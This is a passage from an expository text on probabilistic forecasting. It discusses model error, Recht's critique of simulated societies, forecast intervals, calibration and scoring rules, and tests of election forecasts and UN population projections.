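After seven years the forecast is still fairly accurate, but after ten the model predicts an almost empty pond when the real one is a third full. A forecaster who ran the model from many starting values close to 0.3 would get a distribution, but for a time it could put much of its probability on the wrong values. Frigg and colleagues imagine someone who uses the model's probabilities to set betting odds and goes bankrupt.

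Winsberg and Goodwin replied in *The Adventures of Climate Science in the Sweet Land of Idle Arguments* (2016). They read the case as an argument by analogy from simple examples like the pond to the large models that scientists use, and point out that its strength depends on how similar the two are. They defend several distinctions that limit how far the argument applies to many climate projections.

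How much a structural error matters depends on the kind of quantity being forecast. The error that ruins the forecast for year ten barely changes the long-run average share of fish, which is 0.500 in the model and about 0.498 under the true rule. A forecaster who wanted to know how much food the pond needs over a century could safely use the wrong model.

This does not refute the second premise, because small changes in structure can also affect long-run behaviour. If the 4 in the model were 3.82, the population would fluctuate irregularly forever, but at 3.83 it would settle into a cycle of three values. A modeller who knew the number only to the nearest tenth could not tell which to expect.

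For social forecasts, a lot depends on whether small errors in the rules grow. They do not grow in the town's basic model, where an error of 0.005 in the take-up probability changes the forecast by five claimants. Epidemics near the point where they either grow or die out are much more sensitive, and CovidSim missed the recorded deaths even with 19 uncertain parameters. City models lie in between because most households stay where they are from one year to the next, which keeps errors from doubling every year as they do in the pond.

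The fourth premise can be tested with data. Nobody can calculate how far a model is from an unknown truth, but researchers can measure how often its past forecasts were right, as they did in Eugene. If its intervals have contained the actual outcomes as often as they should, over similar periods and for similar quantities, that record is the separate evidence the conclusion requires. Without such a record, the argument is strong, and a probability from a nonlinear social model describes only the model.

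### Recht's criticism of simulated societies

Recht (2026), in *Limits to Simulated Growth*, is sceptical as much because of the modellers as because of the mathematics. Recht's main example is Jay Forrester, an engineer who used computer simulations around 1970 to advise on city and world policy. In Forrester's simulations of cities, job creation, training, federal subsidies and low-cost housing made urban decline worse. Recht remarks that a dispassionate observer might say the simulation matched Forrester's politics. Forrester's world model later predicted collapse by 2071, and a team led by Dennis Meadows used it for the bestseller *The Limits to Growth* (1972).

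The strongest form of the criticism starts from the modeller's freedom. A simulated society contains hundreds of choices about who does what and why, and its builder adjusts them until the output seems realistic. What seems realistic depends on what the builder already believes, so agreement between the model and those beliefs is not evidence for either. Users then change the settings, watch the simulated world respond, and come to trust it as if they had visited it. Recht takes this point from the historian Kevin Baker, who argues that developers often made simulations captivating on purpose. The feedback effects that make simulation attractive also make it fragile, because one bad modelling choice, like any other small change, can have surprising consequences.

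Monte Carlo propagation does not fix any of this. If Forrester had drawn 10,000 parameter sets, every run would still have included his rule that cheap housing attracts more people than the job market can support. The result would have looked more scientific because it came with a probability, but the model's rules would still have largely determined the conclusion.

Recht's historical evidence is weaker than his argument. He writes that neither the doom predicted in *The Limits to Growth* nor Forrester's predictions about cities came true. But 2071 is still 45 years away, and Meadows's team published alternative scenarios without probabilities, so it is hard to say what would count as a failure. It is fair to criticise that vagueness, but a forecast distribution at least removes it. If someone publishes an 80 per cent interval for each of 219 districts, as the Seattle planners did, others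 can show that they were wrong.

Recht does not object to all simulation. Most people in his seminar were comfortable with using language models to imitate survey respondents as one part of a prediction system, provided that someone then tests the system against real outcomes. If the system passes, it does not matter whether the simulated people resemble real ones. UrbanSim did well by that standard, though only for one quantity in one place, Eugene, where its intervals were about right even though its simulated households are crude.

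Newer simulated societies, in which language models play the role of people, have a shorter track record, though some researchers do check them against real data. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) compares 30 runs of a simulated technology forum, with identical parameters and different seeds, to 30 separate month-long periods from Voat, a real forum. Repeated observations on both sides let the researchers distinguish chance differences from systematic ones, which they could not do with a single run. The comparison covers activity, contact networks and toxic language. It shows whether the simulated forum resembles an existing one, but a forecast of how users would react to a new moderation rule would need a separate test.

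Recht's criticism applies most strongly to untried policies, which are also the ones governments most want to simulate. A model's accuracy in ordinary years is weak evidence that it will forecast their effects well. The town could first send its letter to a few randomly chosen streets and record the model's forecast for them before the claims come in. If the model forecast 120 claims from 200 households and only 80 came in, the council would know, before budgeting for all 1,000 households, that the parameters, the rules or both were wrong.

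## How to read the spread of a forecast

The council cannot budget from a list of 1,000 simulated outcomes, so the forecaster usually condenses them into a forecast interval, a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. To get a 90 per cent interval, the forecaster sorts the outcomes and cuts off the lowest and highest 5 per cent. With the pilot of 20 households, the remaining outcomes range from about 243 to 585 claimants.

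### What a 90 per cent interval means

A forecaster who publishes this range is saying that the number of claimants has a 90 per cent probability of falling inside it. Some values in the range are more likely than others. For example, a total near 400 is about three times as likely as one near 250. Some intervals also contain values that are almost impossible. In the infection example, cases either fell to about a third or grew almost 14-fold, so any interval that includes both results also includes the almost impossible values between them.

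The 90 per cent is conditional on the model, the prior, the data and every input the forecaster held fixed. Another forecaster might expect take-up of about 60 per cent from experience with similar benefits, and give that experience the weight of 20 households. The prior would then be Beta(12, 8), the same pilot data would give a posterior of Beta(20, 20), and the 90 per cent interval would become about 370 to 630. Both calculations are correct, and the intervals differ because the forecasters disagree about how relevant the other benefits are to this one.

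Fixed inputs are easier to overlook because the spread of the output doesn't include their uncertainty. The town's forecaster assumed exactly 1,000 eligible households. If that number had a standard deviation of 100, the standard deviation of the forecast would rise from 103.6 to about 112. Interpreting a published interval therefore requires knowing which inputs varied between runs. If only the seed varied, the interval reflects only chance variation.

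### Averages and actual outcomes

An interval for the average outcome (an expected value) can be much narrower than an interval for the actual one (a predicted value). Suppose the council had paid for a pilot of 20,000 households, of which 8,000 claimed. The 90 per cent interval would then be 394 to 406 for the average number of claimants in a town like this, and 374 to 426 for next year's actual number. If the council mistook the first interval for the second, it would expect the actual number to fall outside the range one time in ten, but this would happen more than seven times in ten.

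Larger studies make this mistake more serious, because only the interval for the average keeps shrinking as data accumulate.

Error bars can show either the precision of an average or the variation between individual cases, so the two are easy to confuse on a chart. *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) cites a review of articles published in *Nature Methods* in 2012. The error bars showed standard errors, which describe the precision of an average, in 49 per cent of cases, and standard deviations, which describe the variation, in 42 per cent. In 5 per cent, the articles did not specify which.

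Hofman and colleagues tested how much the choice matters by asking 2,351 people, recruited online, to imagine competing in a game of sliding boulders across ice, with a prize of 250 "Ice Dollars" for the longest slide. Players could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, compared with 100 for the standard one. Individual slides varied with a standard deviation of 15.3 metres, so the special boulder would win only 57 per cent of the time. That is seven percentage points better than even odds, which adds about 18 Ice Dollars to a player's expected winnings.

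Some participants saw 95 per cent intervals for the average distance, calculated from 1,000 slides of each boulder. These were about two metres wide and clearly separate. Others saw intervals for individual slides, which ran from about 70 to 130 metres for the standard boulder and were only four metres higher for the special one. Participants who saw the intervals for averages were willing to pay more for the special boulder and overestimated its effect.

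A second experiment added two displays. One showed the intervals for averages on the wider scale used for individual slides, and this reduced the error somewhat. The other was an animation in which each frame showed a random individual outcome. The animation and the intervals for individual slides led to the most accurate answers.

Those participants were members of the public. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues (2023) ran three randomised experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and tenure-track academics. All the participants saw the same scientific findings, but in different charts. One chart showed only the precision of the estimated averages, another only the variation in individual outcomes, and a third both. The participants then answered questions about the size and importance of the findings.

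Showing only the precision of the estimated average is the more common practice, and it led even these experts to overestimate treatment effects significantly. Also showing the spread of individual outcomes made their perceptions more accurate and, on average, did not change their other impressions of the results. Showing both intervals in a forecast therefore has little downside, with labels such as "average for towns like this" and "this town next year".

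### Comparing two policies

Suppose the council is considering the reminder letter, which would persuade one in ten of the households that would not otherwise claim. The 90 per cent interval is 243 to 585 claimants without the letter and about 318 to 627 with it. These intervals mostly overlap, so a council that compared them might conclude that the letter's effect was too uncertain to justify paying for the letter.

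The overlap is irrelevant here because both forecasts depend on the same unknown take-up probability. The council needs the distribution of the difference between them, which the forecaster gets by running both policies with the same parameter draws. The average gain has a 90 per cent interval of 42 to 76 households, which is narrow enough to compare with the cost of postage.

Overlapping intervals can mislead readers about whether two forecasts differ, even when the forecasts are independent. Suppose two independent forecasts have means of 100 and 130, each with a standard deviation of 10. Their 95 per cent intervals, 80 to 120 and 110 to 150, overlap. The difference has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10^2 + 10^2}$, or 14.1, so its 95 per cent interval runs from 2 to 58 and excludes zero.

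Giving each household the same random number under both policies lets the simulation compare the same households with and without a letter. If the seeds differ, chance adds noise to each difference, and the standard deviation of the gain rises from about 13 households to 24. Using the same seed does not always prevent this in a large model, because one extra claim early in the run may shift the sequence and give every later household a number meant for another.

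Only one of the two futures will happen, so nobody can tell from any data whether a household that claimed with the letter would have claimed without it. The council could still estimate the average difference by sending the letter to randomly chosen streets.

### The Seattle viaduct

Seattle faced a much more expensive choice of this kind. The Alaskan Way Viaduct, an elevated highway on the waterfront, carried about 110,000 cars a day, and an earthquake had damaged it in 2001. In January 2009 the city's mayor, the county executive and the state governor announced plans for a tunnel costing about $4.25 billion. A cheaper option was to remove the viaduct and improve the streets and public transport. The state transport department had predicted that a morning trip through the city would take about 10 minutes longer with this option than with a new elevated highway, without indicating how uncertain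 that figure was.

Ševčíková and colleagues forecast average commuting times in 2020 under two scenarios, using Bayesian melding to allow for model error. In one, the city replaced the viaduct with a route of the same capacity. In the other, which the researchers meant to be unrealistically bad, the city demolished the viaduct in 2010 and did nothing to compensate. They combined UrbanSim with the region's travel model so that simulated households and businesses could move, and workers could change jobs, in response to traffic.

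For the 14 trips that did not use the viaduct, the differences between the scenarios were centred close to zero. For the eight that did, the median delay ranged from 1.5 to 9.2 minutes and averaged 6.1. The 95 per cent interval for the difference included zero in all eight cases.

Removing the viaduct could still cause delays even if the 95 per cent interval for the delay includes zero. Suppose the forecast delay on one route has a normal distribution with a mean of 6 minutes and a standard deviation of 6 minutes. The interval runs from about −6 to 18 minutes, but the probability of some delay is 84 per cent, and a delay of 12 minutes is as plausible as no delay. A planner should weigh the whole distribution against the cost of the tunnel, without giving zero special status.

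Doctors often make the same mistake with medical trials. In *Crossing the null does not mean "no effect"*, Agarwal and colleagues surveyed internal medicine physicians about results with wide confidence intervals. When the interval included the value for no effect, fewer than 20 per cent recognised that the estimate pointed to an effect.

The eight positive medians in Seattle are also not eight separate pieces of evidence. The routes overlap, some substantially, so an error in the simulated traffic on one stretch of road would affect several of them. Ševčíková and colleagues therefore warn against running a standard statistical test on the average.

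The width of the intervals depended heavily on a small set of data. The travel model had predicted times roughly twice as long as the actual ones for 14 trips in 2005, none of which used the viaduct. The researchers halved its results and added a random error of about 14 per cent. On a 30-minute route, that error has a standard deviation of about 4 minutes. If it is drawn separately for each scenario, the difference between the scenarios has a standard deviation of about 6 minutes, as large as the typical median delay. But a model that overestimates one scenario will probably overestimate the other, and a percentage error shared by both changes a 6-minute delay by less than a minute. Whether the interval includes zero can therefore depend only on whether the errors are drawn separately or shared.

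The travel model took about 16 hours to simulate one year, so the researchers used only four parameter sets for each scenario: three random draws and the best estimate. For each set they drew five versions of where households and jobs would be in 2020, and for each version they drew 1,000 travel times from the error distribution. The 20,000 travel times per scenario therefore come from only 20 simulated patterns of households and jobs. Four parameter sets would be far too few if the parameters mattered much, but the small number is more defensible because the team had found that UrbanSim's parameters contributed little to the uncertainty.

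The state's study and this one are hard to compare directly, because they covered different years and the state's model assumed that nobody moved house or changed jobs. A newspaper reported three delays from the state's study. The two 10-minute delays fell within this study's intervals, but the 13-minute delay did not. Ševčíková and colleagues acknowledge that their travel model left out local streets and traffic signals, so it may have underestimated congestion downtown.

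### Calibration and sharpness

A forecaster is calibrated if stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies, so that about 90 per cent of outcomes fall inside the 90 per cent intervals. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast distributions are, so sharper forecasts have narrower intervals. Anyone can measure sharpness as soon as the forecasts are published, but measuring calibration requires waiting for the outcomes.

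A narrow interval may reflect good information or overconfidence, and a wide one may reflect a real lack of information or a poor model. Even calibrated intervals can be uninformative. If no town has more than 1,000 claimants, someone could forecast "0 to 1,000 claimants" for nine towns out of ten and "more than 1,000" for the tenth, and the intervals would contain the outcome 90 per cent of the time. The council needs the narrowest intervals that are still calibrated.

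Scoring rules measure both properties at once. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose half the households in some town have children and claim with probability 0.6, while the others claim with probability 0.2. Three forecasters predict each household's decision:

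| Forecast for families with children | Forecast for other households | Calibrated? | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | Yes | 0.240 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | Yes | 0.200 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | No | 0.256 |

The second forecaster beats the first by using information about children. The third uses the same information and makes the sharpest forecasts, but scores worst because they are too extreme.

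A single outcome can give the worse forecasting method the better score. For a 90 per cent interval, a common scoring rule adds the interval's width to 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, and lower scores are better. The town's plug-in forecast has an interval of 375 to 425, and its full forecast distribution has one of 243 to 585. If 410 households claim, the plug-in forecast scores 50 and the full one 342. If 500 claim, the plug-in forecast scores 1,550 and the full one still scores 342. Averaged over the full forecast distribution, the plug-in forecast scores roughly 1,250 and the full one roughly 430.

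Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has bad runs. With 20 independent 90 per cent intervals, we expect two misses, but there is about a 13 per cent chance of four or more and a 12 per cent chance of none. Neither result would be good evidence of a fault. Conversely, a forecaster whose "90 per cent" intervals really contain only 75 per cent of outcomes has a 23 per cent chance of missing fewer than four.

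A tester who accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm needs about 70 independent forecasts to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that 90 per cent intervals really contain only 80 per cent of outcomes. Few social forecasters can collect 70 independent outcomes. Eugene had 295 zones, but their outcomes were not independent because the zones shared one economy.

### Why election forecasts take so long to test

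Four forecasters put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning the 2016 American presidential election at 72, 91, 98 and 99 per cent on the morning of the vote, according to *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017). Clinton lost, a result to which the first forecaster had given a probability of 28 per cent and the last 1 per cent. By Bayes' theorem, her loss made the first forecast 28 times more credible relative to the last than it had been before.

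That is substantial evidence against the forecast of 99 per cent, but it does not show that 72 per cent was right. A forecast of 40 per cent would have scored better than any of the four. A forecaster who always gives the favourite 72 per cent should expect the favourite to lose more than one election in four.

Grimmer, Knox and Westwood argued in 2024 that assessing the reliability of presidential forecasts may take decades. A simple calculation supports them. Suppose a forecaster always gives the favourite a 90 per cent chance of winning, but the true chance is 70 per cent. A test with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm would need about 20 elections, or 80 years, to have a roughly three-in-four chance of detecting the error. If the forecaster says 70 per cent and the true chance is 60, the same test would need about 136 elections, or more than 500 years, to have an 80 per cent chance of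 detecting it. The forecaster's methods, the parties and the polls would change long before then.

Forecasters also publish probabilities for individual states, which seems to provide many more tests. But polling errors tend to go in the same direction in many states at once. If $m$ outcomes have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, their average is only as precise as the average of

$$\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

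independent outcomes. Ten close states with a correlation of 0.7 are worth about 1.4 independent ones.

Repeated forecasts of the same race have a similar problem. To check calibration, *How time and pollster history affect U.S. election forecasts* (2024) groups presidential forecasts from July to November of 2012, 2016 and 2020 by their stated probability and plots how often the candidates in each group won. A July forecast and an October forecast for the same state share one result, and the results for all the states come from the same three national elections. The paper also finds that its extended model predicted swing-state margins better than FiveThirtyEight, a well-known forecasting site, from September 2020 onwards, which is encouraging but covers only one election.

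Margins are more informative than wins and losses because they show how large each error was. Suppose a forecaster gives a normal distribution for the national margin, but the errors are twice as large as its standard deviation implies. Seven elections, held over 28 years, would give about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fault.

Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, notes that knowing election forecasts influences how people vote. If a confident forecast persuades some of the favourite's supporters to stay at home, the result can no longer be used to check the forecast as it stood before publication.

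### The United Nations population projections

The United Nations faces an even harder test with its population projections, which extend to 2100. In July 2014 it published official probabilistic projections for every country for the first time, as Ševčíková, Li and colleagues (2015) describe in *Age-Specific Mortality and Fertility Rates for Probabilistic Population Projections*. The method propagates parameter uncertainty as the town's forecaster does, though on a much larger scale:

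1. Fit a model of the total fertility rate, the average number of children a woman would have at current birth rates, and another of life expectancy.
2. Draw a complete future path of both quantities for every country to 2100.
3. Convert each path into rates of birth and death at every age.
4. Apply these rates to the population, year after year.
5. Repeat with many paths, and collect the results.

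*Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations* (2014) explains that UN analysts previously chose each country's curve from a small number of predetermined ones. The new method estimates the curves from data with a hierarchical model, which assumes that the parameters for different countries come from a common distribution. Estimates for a country with short or unreliable records therefore also draw on data from other countries. Each simulated path includes both uncertainty about the parameters and random variation around the expected trend, so the results form a forecast distribution of outcomes, not just of averages.

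The fourth step is the cohort-component method, which is mostly bookkeeping. If $N_{a,t}$ is the number of people aged $a$ in year $t$, $s_{a,t}$ is the share of them who survive the year, and $M_{a,t}$ is net migration, then

$$N_{a+1,\,t+1} = s_{a,t}\,N_{a,t} + M_{a,t}$$

The probability that world population will peak this century is the share of simulated futures in which it does. If population peaks before 2100 in 8,000 out of 10,000 simulated futures, the probability is 80 per cent.

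A simulation has to draw the paths for different countries jointly, for the same reason that applies to households with a shared take-up probability. The UN covers 237 countries and areas. If they were all the same size and each forecast had an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent, the error for the world would have a standard deviation of 0.65 per cent. With a correlation of 0.2 between countries, it would be 4.5 per cent.

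According to the United Nations, the 2024 edition of World Population Prospects was the first to include probabilistic projections of net international migration. In earlier editions, the intervals for countries with a lot of migration left out one of the main sources of uncertainty about their future population. The addition matters much less for the world total, because every emigrant from one country is an immigrant to another. Migration affects the global peak only indirectly, for example if migrants have fewer children than they would have had at home.

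Liu and Raftery (2018), in *Accounting for Uncertainty About Past Values In Probabilistic Projections*, point out that the UN's projections treated official estimates of past fertility as exact, even in countries where those estimates relied heavily on surveys. They fitted the model to earlier data, forecast later years and counted how often the forecast intervals contained the later values. The existing method's intervals did so somewhat less often than stated. Liu and Raftery then added the bias and measurement error of each data source to the model. The intervals widened for countries that relied on surveys, and the share of later values inside the intervals came close to the stated level.

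This is useful evidence about fertility forecasts, but it does not test the probability of a global peak, because we will observe only one twenty-first century. Good forecasts of total population in 2050 would not test it either, because much of the growth until then follows from the population's current age structure. The United Nations attributes about 1.4 billion people, 79 per cent of the growth it expects by 2054, to today's large number of young people. Population near 2100 depends much more on the birth rates of people who are not yet born.

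Other methods give different answers. Swanson (2025), in *A new approach to probabilistic population forecasting with an application to Estonia*, applied a simpler measure of uncertainty to world projections and got results similar to the UN's but with more uncertainty. According to a Chinese news report on their paper, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平* (2026), the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author predict that world population will peak at 9 billion in 2056. They found that fertility was still falling in 219 countries and territories, none of which showed a clear long-term stabilisation. The UN expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Its 80 per cent figure is conditional on its own model, so it does not include the possibility that a model like the economists' is right.

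Very small probabilities depend even more on the model. For 24 countries where population has peaked and women now have fewer than 1.4 children on average, the UN gives a 0.1 per cent probability that fertility will return to 2.1 or higher within 30 years. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the model has missed something important, and that the probability of a recovery would then be 10 per cent. The reader's overall probability is 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 0.1, or about 0.6 per cent, six times the UN's figure.

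### From 30 to 80 per cent

The probability of crossing a threshold can change quickly when the central forecast is close to that threshold. Between 2013 and 2024, the UN's probability that world population would peak this century rose from around 30 to 80 per cent, while its population forecast for 2100 fell by only about 700 million, or 6 per cent. Population has peaked by 2100 roughly when its growth rate that year is negative. If the forecast distribution of that growth rate is normal and keeps the same width, the mean must fall by 1.4 standard deviations to raise the probability from 30 to 80 per cent.

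A coherent forecaster, one who always updates by Bayes' theorem, should sometimes make large revisions, so a revision this large doesn't by itself show that the first forecast was bad. Today's probability must equal the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each one is. Otherwise the forecaster would already expect to change the forecast in a particular direction, and should change it now. Statisticians call this equality the martingale property.

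It limits how often a forecast can rise from 30 to 80 per cent. Imagine 1,000 unrelated events to which a coherent forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance. The forecaster expects about 300 of them to happen. Suppose the probability later reached 80 per cent for 500 of them. At least 400 of those should then happen, which is already too many. If $q$ is the probability of ever reaching 80 per cent, then

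$$0.8\,q \le 0.3$$

so $q$ can be at most 0.375. The rise in the UN's figure is therefore not proof of a fault, since a coherent forecaster could have up to a 37.5 per cent chance of making it.

The limit is loose, however, because the forecaster reaches it only if the probability of every event that never gets to 80 per cent falls to zero. If those probabilities instead averaged 20 per cent when the comparison was made, the chance of a rise to 80 per cent would be one in six. The limit also covers the whole period until the outcome is known, whereas the UN's figure rose within about a decade.

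The size of the change is another check. *Tension vs. excitement during NBA games*, a post on a statistics blog, describes an index that measures how exciting a basketball game was by how far the graph of a team's winning probability moved. A coherent forecaster's squared changes must add up, on average, to $p(1-p)$ by the time the outcome is known, where $p$ is the starting probability. For 30 per cent this is 0.21. The change from 0.3 to 0.8 between 2013 and 2024, squared, is 0.25. The UN's probability therefore moved more in about a decade than a coherent forecaster would expect by the end of the century. This single case is mild evidence that the earlier forecast was overconfident or projected fertility that was too high.

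Both calculations assume that the forecaster keeps the same model and only adds data. The UN also revises its methods and its estimates of the past between editions, so those revisions may have caused some of the change. To separate the effect of these revisions from that of new data, researchers could run the 2013 model with the data available in 2024, and count how many countries' recent fertility rates fell outside the intervals published in 2013. If most of these rates fell below the intervals, researchers would have to allow for a shared cause before treating each country as separate evidence.

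In October 2026 the UN Population Division still listed the 2024 edition as its flagship report. If the UN's 80 per cent probability is coherent, the possible rises and falls in that figure in the next edition should balance once each is weighted by its size and probability. Anyone who can already predict that the figure will rise, because recent births have again been lower than the UN expected, has a reason to use a higher probability now.
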